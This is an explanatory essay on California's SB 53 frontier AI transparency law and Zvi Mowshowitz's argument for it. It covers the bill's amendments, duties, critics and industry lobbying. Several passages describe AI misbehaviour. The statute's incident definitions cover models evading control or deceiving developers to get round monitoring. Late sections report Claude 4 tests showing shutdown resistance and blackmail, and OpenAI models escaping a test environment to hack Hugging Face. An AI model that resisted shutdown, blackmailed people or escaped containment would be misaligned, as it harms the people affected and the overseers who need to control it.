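# Zvi Mowshowitz's case for California SB 53 as a modest transparency law

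## What does SB 53 require, and how did the bill change before it was signed?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, followed the bill through 2025 in his weekly coverage of AI and argued that it required little of the companies but was still worth having. The law's requirements are easy to get wrong because the bill went through several quite different versions, and descriptions of the early ones stayed in circulation.

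### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The year before, Wiener had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes what SB 1047 would have required. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant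 to train such models. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence.

Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller and specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules based more firmly on evidence.

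To supply that footing, the governor convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group reasoned that developers know more about the risks of their models than anyone else, and cited the tobacco industry's silence about its own research as a warning. It favoured public disclosure of risks and safeguards and a system for reporting incidents, and suggested protecting employees who report conduct that is dangerous and against company policy but breaks no law. The group thought disclosure alone was not enough, because a developer can disclose only what it has found out, so it also called for third-party assessment. The three leaders summed up their approach as "trust but verify", and repeated the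 phrase in their statement for the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and from February it was a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, not a response to that report. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the spring version, which would have protected employees who reported critical risks and planned a state computing cluster called CalCompute. It applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for a model, a threshold separate from the summer version's $100 million in revenue. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Later committee papers print that vote on their first page, but the version the Senate passed did not require developers to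 publish a safety plan.

Wiener added the transparency requirements on 8 July, when he amended the bill in the Assembly to require published safety protocols, reports on new models and reports of incidents. On 16 July the privacy committee added annual third-party audits from 2030, a scale of fines, and a revenue threshold meant to spare smaller companies. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported the committee's vote as 9–0. LegiScan lists it as 9–0 in its history of the bill but 10–0 in its list of roll calls.

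By 2 September the bill had become narrower. Its revenue threshold was $500 million, and a floor analysis of that date, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), no longer listed audits among the provisions. The analysis still included an industry group's complaint about the $100 million computing-cost test, although that test had been removed by then. Further amendments on 5 September added lighter duties for developers below the revenue threshold and redirected incident reports from the Attorney General to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29–8 the next day. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, but the office's staff wrote it before the roll call was available.

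### Who and what the law covers

SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. The enacted text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company can qualify.

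Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", and the term is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Legislative summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, but serious injuries count too. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

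- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this wording, the definition seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a model, whereas the July draft covered models that merely assist in one. The law also excludes information that a user could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and losses in share value.

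### The duties

The heaviest duty is the safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". A large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- applies mitigations, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
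- uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them;
- manages the risks of its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The framework must also cover internal governance, the use of national and international standards, and how the developer keeps the framework up to date. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

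The statute does not fix the content of these frameworks. A developer could set high thresholds and promise light mitigations and still comply with the wording of the law, but it may not publish one framework and follow another. Bloomberg Law reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, told the July hearing that companies would define their own protocols and make them public, "and then they will have to follow them".

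Developers must publish a shorter document, the transparency report, by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For every frontier developer, the report must include little more than a product page would: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains the same information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related material, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

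Release means making the model available to outsiders, so a model used only by a company's own staff does not require a transparency report. But a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

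Incident reports go to the same office, and here all frontier developers have the duty. They have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
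- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state. The public may also file reports. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. It may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, which developers could then follow instead.

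The law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A statement does not violate the law if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

State law already protected employees who report a breach of law. SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that may not break any law, but only for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not stop these employees from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause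 to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. In court, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

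Only the Attorney General can enforce the publication and reporting duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. These fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under the statute. Its employees could still sue it for retaliation.

The remaining provisions concern government. The Act overrides local ordinances adopted in 2025 or later that regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, if the Legislature funds one. It also requires the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* team to advise the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions of frontier model and developer are still appropriate. The department took public comments for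 its first review until 1 June 2026.

### What changed between July and September

Staff wrote a second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), for the last committee hearing, on 11 September. It lists the ways the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the bill as the committee amended it on 16 July with the law that Newsom signed.

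| Provision | July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030, on compliance with the developer's own protocol | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties for frontier developers below it |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for a repeated, knowing and dangerous violation | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers, board members | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
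| False statements | A flat ban | An exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if death or injury results |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

Compared with the July text, the enacted law sets a much lower maximum fine for the worst repeat offenders but a higher one for ordinary violators, at least on paper. The July text's $10 million maximum applied only to a second or later violation that was both knowing and dangerous. A first violation of that kind carried at most $1 million. Milder violations carried at most $100,000 or $10,000, and a company that innocently missed a deadline could avoid the fine on its first offence by fixing the problem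 within 30 days. The enacted law has no such grace period, and its $1 million maximum covers every kind of violation. The bill also became firmer about safety protocols. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish them, and by 2 September the bill also required developers to "comply with" them.

Removing the audits weakened the bill. Each year an independent auditor with access to the company's internal material would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge. The committee had compared a regime without such checks to letting students grade their own exams. Without audits, the state depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and its own investigations to learn that a company has departed from its framework, so the law is weaker on the "verify" half of the working group's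 "trust but verify" formula.

### Three developers

Suppose a company had revenue of $300 million last year and has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations. That is three times the computing threshold, so the company is a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low for it to count as a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents within 15 days or 24 hours, make truthful statements about catastrophic risk, treat covered employees fairly and notify them of their rights. It does not need a safety framework, published risk assessments, summaries of internal use or an anonymous reporting channel, and the $1 million fines do not apply to it. Under the July text, which set the revenue threshold at $100 million, the same company would have had every duty in the bill.

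A company with revenue of $2 billion and the same model is a large frontier developer and must meet all the requirements described above. The largest fine for a single violation would come to 0.05% of its annual revenue.

Suppose instead that the $2 billion company trained a model with 5×10^25 operations, half the threshold. If it had neither trained nor begun to train anything larger, it would not be a frontier developer, and the Act would place no duties on it, however capable the model was. The same model would be at five times the European Union AI Act's default threshold for models with systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations. The company could lose its exemption without training a new model. If it used more than another 5×10^25 operations for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26, and with revenue of $2 billion it would immediately become a large frontier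 developer.

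## Why did Mowshowitz think the bill was worth passing?

Mowshowitz's argument for SB 53 is easiest to follow in two posts. In June 2025, when the governor's working group published its report, Mowshowitz explained what California could gain from transparency rules, and in September, as the bill approached a final vote, argued that it would cost the companies very little. The case is reasonable overall, but the September post is wrong about who the law covers, and neither post discusses what the public lost when legislators dropped the audits.

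### What transparency was for

Mowshowitz expected little from the working group, partly because Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047, had a central role in it. The report was better than expected, and Mowshowitz supported its calls for disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but criticised the group for going no further. Mowshowitz thought the group treated AI as an ordinary technology, for which governments could borrow precedents from other industries and wait for more evidence before acting forcefully.

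This was a large disagreement. In *AI #125* (July 2025), Mowshowitz wrote that keeping humans in control of much more capable AI looked "super hard" and would probably fail. Someone who believes that will not think a disclosure law is enough. But in June Mowshowitz still argued that transparency would achieve a lot for the burden it imposed, and that California had little choice but to pursue it for now. If the state learned what developers were doing and developed the expertise to understand it, officials would later be better able to choose stronger rules and intervene. Mowshowitz urged everyone involved to publicly support putting the group's ideas into practice.

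On this view, most of the benefit comes later and depends on whether officials can use what they have learned. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2025), a legal analysis of the enacted law, argues that the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General both need specialised expertise to evaluate incidents and catastrophic risks. SB 53 sends these offices information, but incident reports will do little for state capacity if nobody there can judge them.

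The bill would also bring some immediate benefit. In a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, said it would produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". Outsiders could compare what developers promised and complain when the promises were poor. Mowshowitz was already doing this in *AI #132 Part 2* (September 2025), where he returned to the published safety framework of Elon Musk's company xAI and called it "no good very bad".

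Mowshowitz admitted that he had not read the working group's whole report, and his description of it as offering nothing beyond transparency is a little unfair. The group also called for third-party assessment, which could count as a form of transparency but was the part of its programme later removed from SB 53.

About a week after Wiener added the transparency requirements, the regulation section of *AI #125* covered the European Union's new Code of Practice, not SB 53. Mowshowitz wrote that the Code's safety section was close to what Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google and OpenAI, already did, but that it went further in places, especially in requiring formal procedures and filed reports. He thought the Code might have "actually useful teeth". That judgement may not apply to SB 53, which has different duties and much smaller fines.

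### The argument about burden

Mowshowitz's September post, *OpenAI #14* (2025), was mainly an attack on OpenAI's lobbying, including a letter that asked Newsom to weaken the bill. He called SB 53 "already very much a compromise bill" and said legislators had since compromised it further by raising the threshold for large companies and dropping third-party audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025) similarly described it as a "watered-down" successor to SB 1047.

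With the June discussion added, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. SB 53 covers only the largest AI developers.
2. They must mainly publish their safety practices and follow them, which they already profess to do.
3. The one substantial expense was outside audits, and the bill no longer requires them.
4. So the claims that the bill would impose a heavy burden, slow progress or drive companies out of California are wrong.
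5. Transparency now would help the state regulate well later.
6. So the bill is worth passing.

Not all of this is in Mowshowitz's own words. The statements about coverage, audits and burden come from *OpenAI #14*, and the point about helping later regulation comes from the June discussion of the working group's report. The point that companies already say they do these things comes more clearly from the bill's other supporters.

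Mowshowitz had defended SB 1047 in a similar way. When Wiener amended that bill in August 2024, Mowshowitz summed up the changes in his newsletter *AI #77* as "Improvements, also big compromises". Later that month, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* (2024), credited Mowshowitz with the view that SB 1047 had become primarily a transparency bill, and added that a governor should sign it.

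As with SB 53, much of Mowshowitz's defence of SB 1047 consisted of testing whether opponents meant what they said. OpenAI had objected that such rules should be federal. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (2024), Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would support an otherwise identical federal law, with federal bodies taking over the state's responsibilities. If it would not, its stated objection was not its real one. Other critics had claimed that the bill would give OpenAI and other large companies a permanent monopoly. Since OpenAI now opposed the bill, Mowshowitz invited those critics to withdraw the claim.

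SB 53 was easier to defend than SB 1047, which would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Supporters of SB 1047 had to argue that this standard was workable, but SB 53 has no such rule. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy writer who thought that the costs of SB 53 outweighed its benefits, conceded in *More on SB 53* (2025) that it was "less onerous and problematic than SB 1047" because it did not regulate how companies develop their models.

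### The mistake about who is covered

OpenAI's letter had expressed concern about the burden on small developers. Mowshowitz replied that a company must now spend "a full $500 million in training compute" for SB 53 to cover it at all. He misstated the threshold, which is $500 million in annual revenue and applies only to the heavier duties.

The mistake may come from an older version of the bill. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* (2025), a commentary on the early draft, describes a bill that applied to developers who had trained models with at least $100 million in compute. If Mowshowitz remembered that test and then read that the threshold had risen to $500 million, he could easily have confused the two. The lighter duties for smaller frontier developers were also very new.

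The error makes the law look narrower than it is. The law's computing threshold is 10^26 operations, and a training run of that size can cost far less than $500 million. For a rough estimate, suppose one AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training and costs $2 an hour to rent. The run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours, and cost about $140 million. The same run will get cheaper as chips improve. If the price of computing halved twice, the run would cost about $35 million, and the law would still apply to whoever paid for it. If the threshold were $500 million in spending instead, increasingly capable models would fall outside the law as computing got cheaper.

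Even at $35 million, a company that trains such a model is not a small business for which a short public report is a serious expense, so the complaint about small developers is weak on the correct figures too. But Mowshowitz's stronger claim, that the law doesn't cover these developers at all, is false, because the lighter duties still apply to them.

### Do companies already do most of this?

In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), Anthropic said it already did the testing and disclosure that the bill would require, and reasoned that if it could do this while growing fast, the other large developers could too. In its endorsement, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. Wiener's supporters also presented the bill as building on companies' voluntary commitments.

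This is good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about other companies. A company that published little, or that published a framework and ignored it, would have more to change. A large frontier developer that breaks its published framework now also risks a fine, whereas breaking a voluntary commitment used to risk embarrassment. The law therefore burdens a company exactly where its practice differs from its public statements, and it is hard to sympathize much with a company that objects to that.

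A more serious worry is that developers will make vaguer promises if those promises can be enforced. Since each developer writes its own framework, a cautious legal department could remove any commitment the company might fail to keep. Mowshowitz did not discuss this in *OpenAI #14*. The case for the bill depends on the published frameworks being informative, and removing commitments would make them less so, though it would not make the law more burdensome.

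### What the audits were worth

Mowshowitz called the audits "the only substantive expense" in the bill, and thought that removing them had eliminated almost all of the little burden anyone could claim it imposed. The same post quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who pointed out that the audits would not have started until 2030 and that the bill was "not that strict to begin with".

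Mowshowitz gave no figures for either the audits or the remaining duties. The remaining duties cost money because staff have to do the required writing and reporting. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue needed ten extra people for this, at $400,000 each. It would spend $4 million a year, or 0.8% of revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the same team would cost 0.04%. The real cost could be several times higher and it still wouldn't be plausible that a company would leave California over it, so Mowshowitz seems to be right about cost.

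But the audits were also the bill's main independent check. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it extensively. An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether the test took place, but a member of the public couldn't tell from reading the framework. The audits would have mattered most for promises about conduct that outsiders never see, including everything a company does with a model before release.

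How much the bill loses without audits depends on what one wanted from it. Public transparency doesn't require them, since outsiders can still read, compare and criticise the frameworks, and false statements about catastrophic risk are still illegal. Brundage argued that SB 53 was stronger on public transparency than the EU Code of Practice, which in his account mostly has companies inform regulators and customers. But Mowshowitz argued in June that transparency would prepare the state to regulate later. For that, officials need to know what companies do as well as what they publish, and without audits they will know much less about what companies do.

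On Mowshowitz's account, removing the audit requirement eliminated nearly all of the bill's cost but left a fair part of its benefit, and made no difference to either before 2030. A law that costs little and does some good can be worth passing even if a slightly more expensive version would have been better. Still, removing the audits also lost some of the benefit, so their absence is not simply a point in the bill's favour.

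### Chilson's objections

In *More on SB 53*, which appeared shortly before the final votes, Chilson offered both criticism and specific amendments. Mowshowitz answers only a small part of that piece in his posts, so most of the answers here come from the statute and other analysts.

A developer must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. One objection, raised by Chilson, is that it's unclear who must have made the changes. If a stranger altered a model whose weights anyone can download, the original developer might not know and could hardly describe the result. Chilson proposed adding a sentence to exclude changes by unaffiliated third parties.

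The statute largely resolves this. The duty arises only when the developer itself releases a new or modified model, so a stranger's release doesn't trigger it. An explicit exclusion would have been clearer, but a fine on these grounds looks unlikely. A commenter on Chilson's post raised the opposite problem. The bill counts the computing used in the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the total for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model might seem to include the original training. Chilson read the bill as covering only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, 10^26 operations. That reading fits the wording better, and it means large companies can avoid the law by licensing a model and customising it.

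Chilson also expected employees to abuse the whistleblower rules. The bill would let an employee facing dismissal seek an injunction by showing "reasonable cause", and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. Chilson thought terms such as "loss of control" were vague enough to make this easy, so a worker with a weak claim could delay a dismissal for months and press for a settlement. The proposed remedies included requiring initial evidence linking the report to the dismissal, and making employees post a bond or risk paying the company's costs.

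The enacted law also limits this danger. The new protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, a small group at most companies, and at trial they must link the punishment to their report. Chilson is probably right that an occasional employee will use the rules tactically, but with so few people eligible, the rules seem unlikely to become a general obstacle to layoffs.

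Chilson also worried that lawyers in unrelated suits could use records of the internal reporting channel's quarterly briefings to show that the board knew of a problem. Chilson predicted careful box-ticking instead of better safety, and suggested protecting the summaries from disclosure in court and sending them to an audit or ethics committee first. This is a sensible concern about incentives, and Mowshowitz's September post does not address it. But directors who might later have to explain why they ignored a warning have a reason to act on it, which is presumably why the legislators wanted them to hear it.

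Chilson's best objection is about the thresholds. A model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a low-revenue company trains it, so a revenue exemption does not fit a law about dangerous capabilities. The test also counts revenue unrelated to AI. Chilson cited an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. If one of them trained a frontier model, it would immediately have the full duties, while a specialised start-up with the same model would not.

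The head of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had written that rules based on model size or computing resources favour large companies over newcomers. Mowshowitz called this a "zombie lie", since such rules apply to large companies and exempt newcomers. This counters the claim that thresholds protect incumbents, but Chilson had already accepted that exempting smaller firms might keep the law from protecting incumbents. Mowshowitz's reply doesn't resolve the exemption's inconsistency with the law's purpose.

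The statute reduces the inconsistency somewhat, because smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents, and the Legislature acknowledged in its findings that their models might need further legislation. Chilson called the exemption coalition-building, which seems correct. But if the risk is real, the inconsistency is a reason to extend the law to more developers. It is a reason to reject the bill only for someone who, like Chilson, already thinks the risks are small and the requirements would do little about them.

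### Do the whistleblower rules protect too few people?

Other critics thought the whistleblower rules were far too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) welcomed the secure channel for concerns and the duty to tell employees about their rights, but objected to the limits on which developers, employees and disclosures the law covers. It warned that people with reasonable concerns might stay silent. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported similar complaints.

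Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against the companies. This is close to Chilson's fear of abuse, so the legislators had already made concessions to that concern, and the critics who wanted wider protection were objecting to those concessions.

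Existing law protects some of the whistleblowers SB 53 leaves out. As LawAI explain, SB 53 adds to California's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry. An engineer at a large frontier developer who does not work on safety might learn that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The company has then broken the Act, so the engineer can report a breach of law under the general statute. If the engineer instead thinks the company is following a dangerously weak framework, there may be no breach to report, and SB 53 protects such a warning only when it comes from the staff responsible for the risk. SB 53 does not protect contractors in either case, and the general statute probably does not either, because it was written for employees.

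Neither the June discussion nor *OpenAI #14* addresses whether the whistleblower protections should cover contractors, though this matters to Mowshowitz's case. LawAI describes the whistleblower provisions as a way to enforce the transparency requirements, and without audits the bill has few others. Contractors often do the testing that a company's framework promises, and protecting them would probably have cost companies much less than an annual audit.

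## How did Mowshowitz judge the companies that fought or backed the bill?

Mowshowitz directed most of his criticism in the fight over SB 53 at OpenAI, though he wrote in *OpenAI #14* that, among AI companies, Meta, xAI and the major Chinese labs were worse and only Anthropic and Google were better. He called himself "relatively well-inclined towards OpenAI" by the standards of people who worry about AI. The company's politics angered him in September and October 2025: a letter to the governor, a new political fund, and subpoenas to its critics. He was mostly right about the letter and about how much the subpoenas demanded, but his account of the motives behind the subpoenas goes further than the evidence.

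### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), never names SB 53, but its main request would have covered the bill. Lehane asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

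OpenAI expected to meet both conditions. It had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it had agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, on testing its models for capabilities relevant to national security. If California had accepted the proposal, SB 53 would probably have required nothing more of OpenAI.

Mowshowitz objected that the letter asked only for a signature on the Code, which is different from complying with it. He also thought a voluntary agreement to run some national security tests was no substitute for regulation. The letter did not explain why even full compliance with the Code would achieve SB 53's purpose. He described the request as "very close to saying California should have no AI safety regulations at all".

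The letter's wording supports him, especially on federal agreements. Lehane set no minimum requirements for such an agreement, so a company might have agreed to test one model for one danger and then owed California no safety framework and no incident reports. The European option was more substantial, because companies use the Code to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. But only European regulators could have acted against a signatory that broke its commitments.

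In July, in *AI #125*, Mowshowitz called the Code "surprisingly excellent" and noted that labs that signed it would have to give outside researchers "jailbroken" versions of their models, with the safeguards disabled, for independent testing. SB 53 has no such requirement. But as Brundage pointed out, SB 53 requires more public disclosure than the Code, so a company could follow the Code and still leave Californians without much of the information that SB 53 was meant to give them.

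*The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), nomadsvagabonds' pseudonymous reply to the letter, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Governments harmonise their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, while each keeps its own power to enforce. Under substitution, compliance with one set of rules counts automatically as compliance with another. Lehane used the language of harmonisation but asked for substitution. SB 53 as signed allows substitution only for incident reports, and only by a federal rule that is at least as strict, a condition Lehane's proposal lacked.

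Some other criticisms of the letter are less fair. Mowshowitz mocked Lehane's concern for small developers because legislators had raised the bill's threshold and dropped the audits. But the Assembly Appropriations Committee made those changes on 29 August, eighteen days after Lehane wrote the letter. Brundage read the letter as a vague threat to pull out of California, but it mentions only startups leaving, because a liability regime might drive them away.

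Lehane also argued that national bodies could carry out safety tests "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information. Mowshowitz said it was false that California lacked the capacity. nomadsvagabonds gave a better answer, that the state should not try to test models for classified weapons risks but can make companies publish their protocols and report incidents. Lehane's point is largely true but has little to do with SB 53, which does not require the state to test any model.

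### The case for one standard

OpenAI's best argument was about the number of laws. The public summary of its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* (2025) referred to 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and warned that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. This is a reasonable worry even if each law is light. If ten states each required a safety framework, with its own definition of catastrophic risk and its own deadline for reporting incidents, a company would have to decide ten times after every incident whether and when to report. Some of that work would fall on the people who should be dealing with the incident. Outsiders would also have ten sets of documents to compare.

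Supporters of SB 53 mostly agreed that a good federal law would be better, so the disagreement was over what states should do without one. Brundage wrote that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal AI legislation, and Mowshowitz added that the only federal proposal to gain any traction would have blocked state action and put nothing in its place. This seems to me the decisive reply, since states had no federal standard to defer to.

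States can also reduce the patchwork by copying one another's laws. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Issie Lapowsky's profile of Lehane for Transformer, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had her state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, rewritten to resemble SB 53 before she signed it in December 2025. Lehane praised her for harmonising the two laws.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout. A month earlier, it had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI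 control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller rivals, though he allowed that the protections might also be necessary. The request is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 letter, but it does not prove that the letter was insincere, because the hacking incident gave the company a new reason to want stricter rules.

### Anthropic and the rest of the industry

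Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the Legislature's final vote. Anthropic and OpenAI both preferred federal rules to a patchwork, but they disagreed about whether California should act. Anthropic wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that as models became more powerful, labs might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals, and that a legal duty would hold them all to the same standard.

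Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, told KQED that the company's tests of Claude 4 had turned up responses such as resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees. Publishing such results invites bad headlines, which gives labs a reason to keep quiet about them.

Anthropic had three reservations, and all of them were about the bill doing too little:

- The threshold of 10^26 operations was an acceptable start but might miss some powerful models.
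- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

The July text had gone some way towards the last of these.

OpenAI suspected that Anthropic's investors were involved in the opposition to its plans. Two of the funders it was interested in, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Mowshowitz found it absurd to suggest that Moskovitz did not care about AI safety and was targeting OpenAI because of his stake, since the regulation Moskovitz funded would generally hurt Anthropic's business. That argument is plausible for strict rules but less convincing for SB 53, which by Anthropic's own account would formalise what the company already did and would bind any competitor that did less. Anthropic's interest and its stated principles both favoured the bill, so we can learn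 little from its endorsement about which mattered more.

According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* (2025), two technology trade associations, CTA and the Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. Google's and Meta's positions are less clear. Wiener's office listed both among the companies whose voluntary safety commitments SB 53 would write into law, but a company that makes a voluntary commitment may not want it to become a legal requirement. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) reports that most technology firms accepted the bill once it was final.

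Mowshowitz did not treat industry lobbying as wrong in itself. In *AI #138 Part 2*, from October 2025, he concluded that the lobbyists who opposed AB 1064, a California child safety bill that Newsom had just vetoed, "seem right". He thought the bill's definition of a companion chatbot would cover ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and that its standard might be impossible to meet. The same post quotes state filings showing that the Chamber of Progress spent nearly $200,000 lobbying the California legislature in the first half of the year, across many bills. Mowshowitz was struck by how small such sums were.

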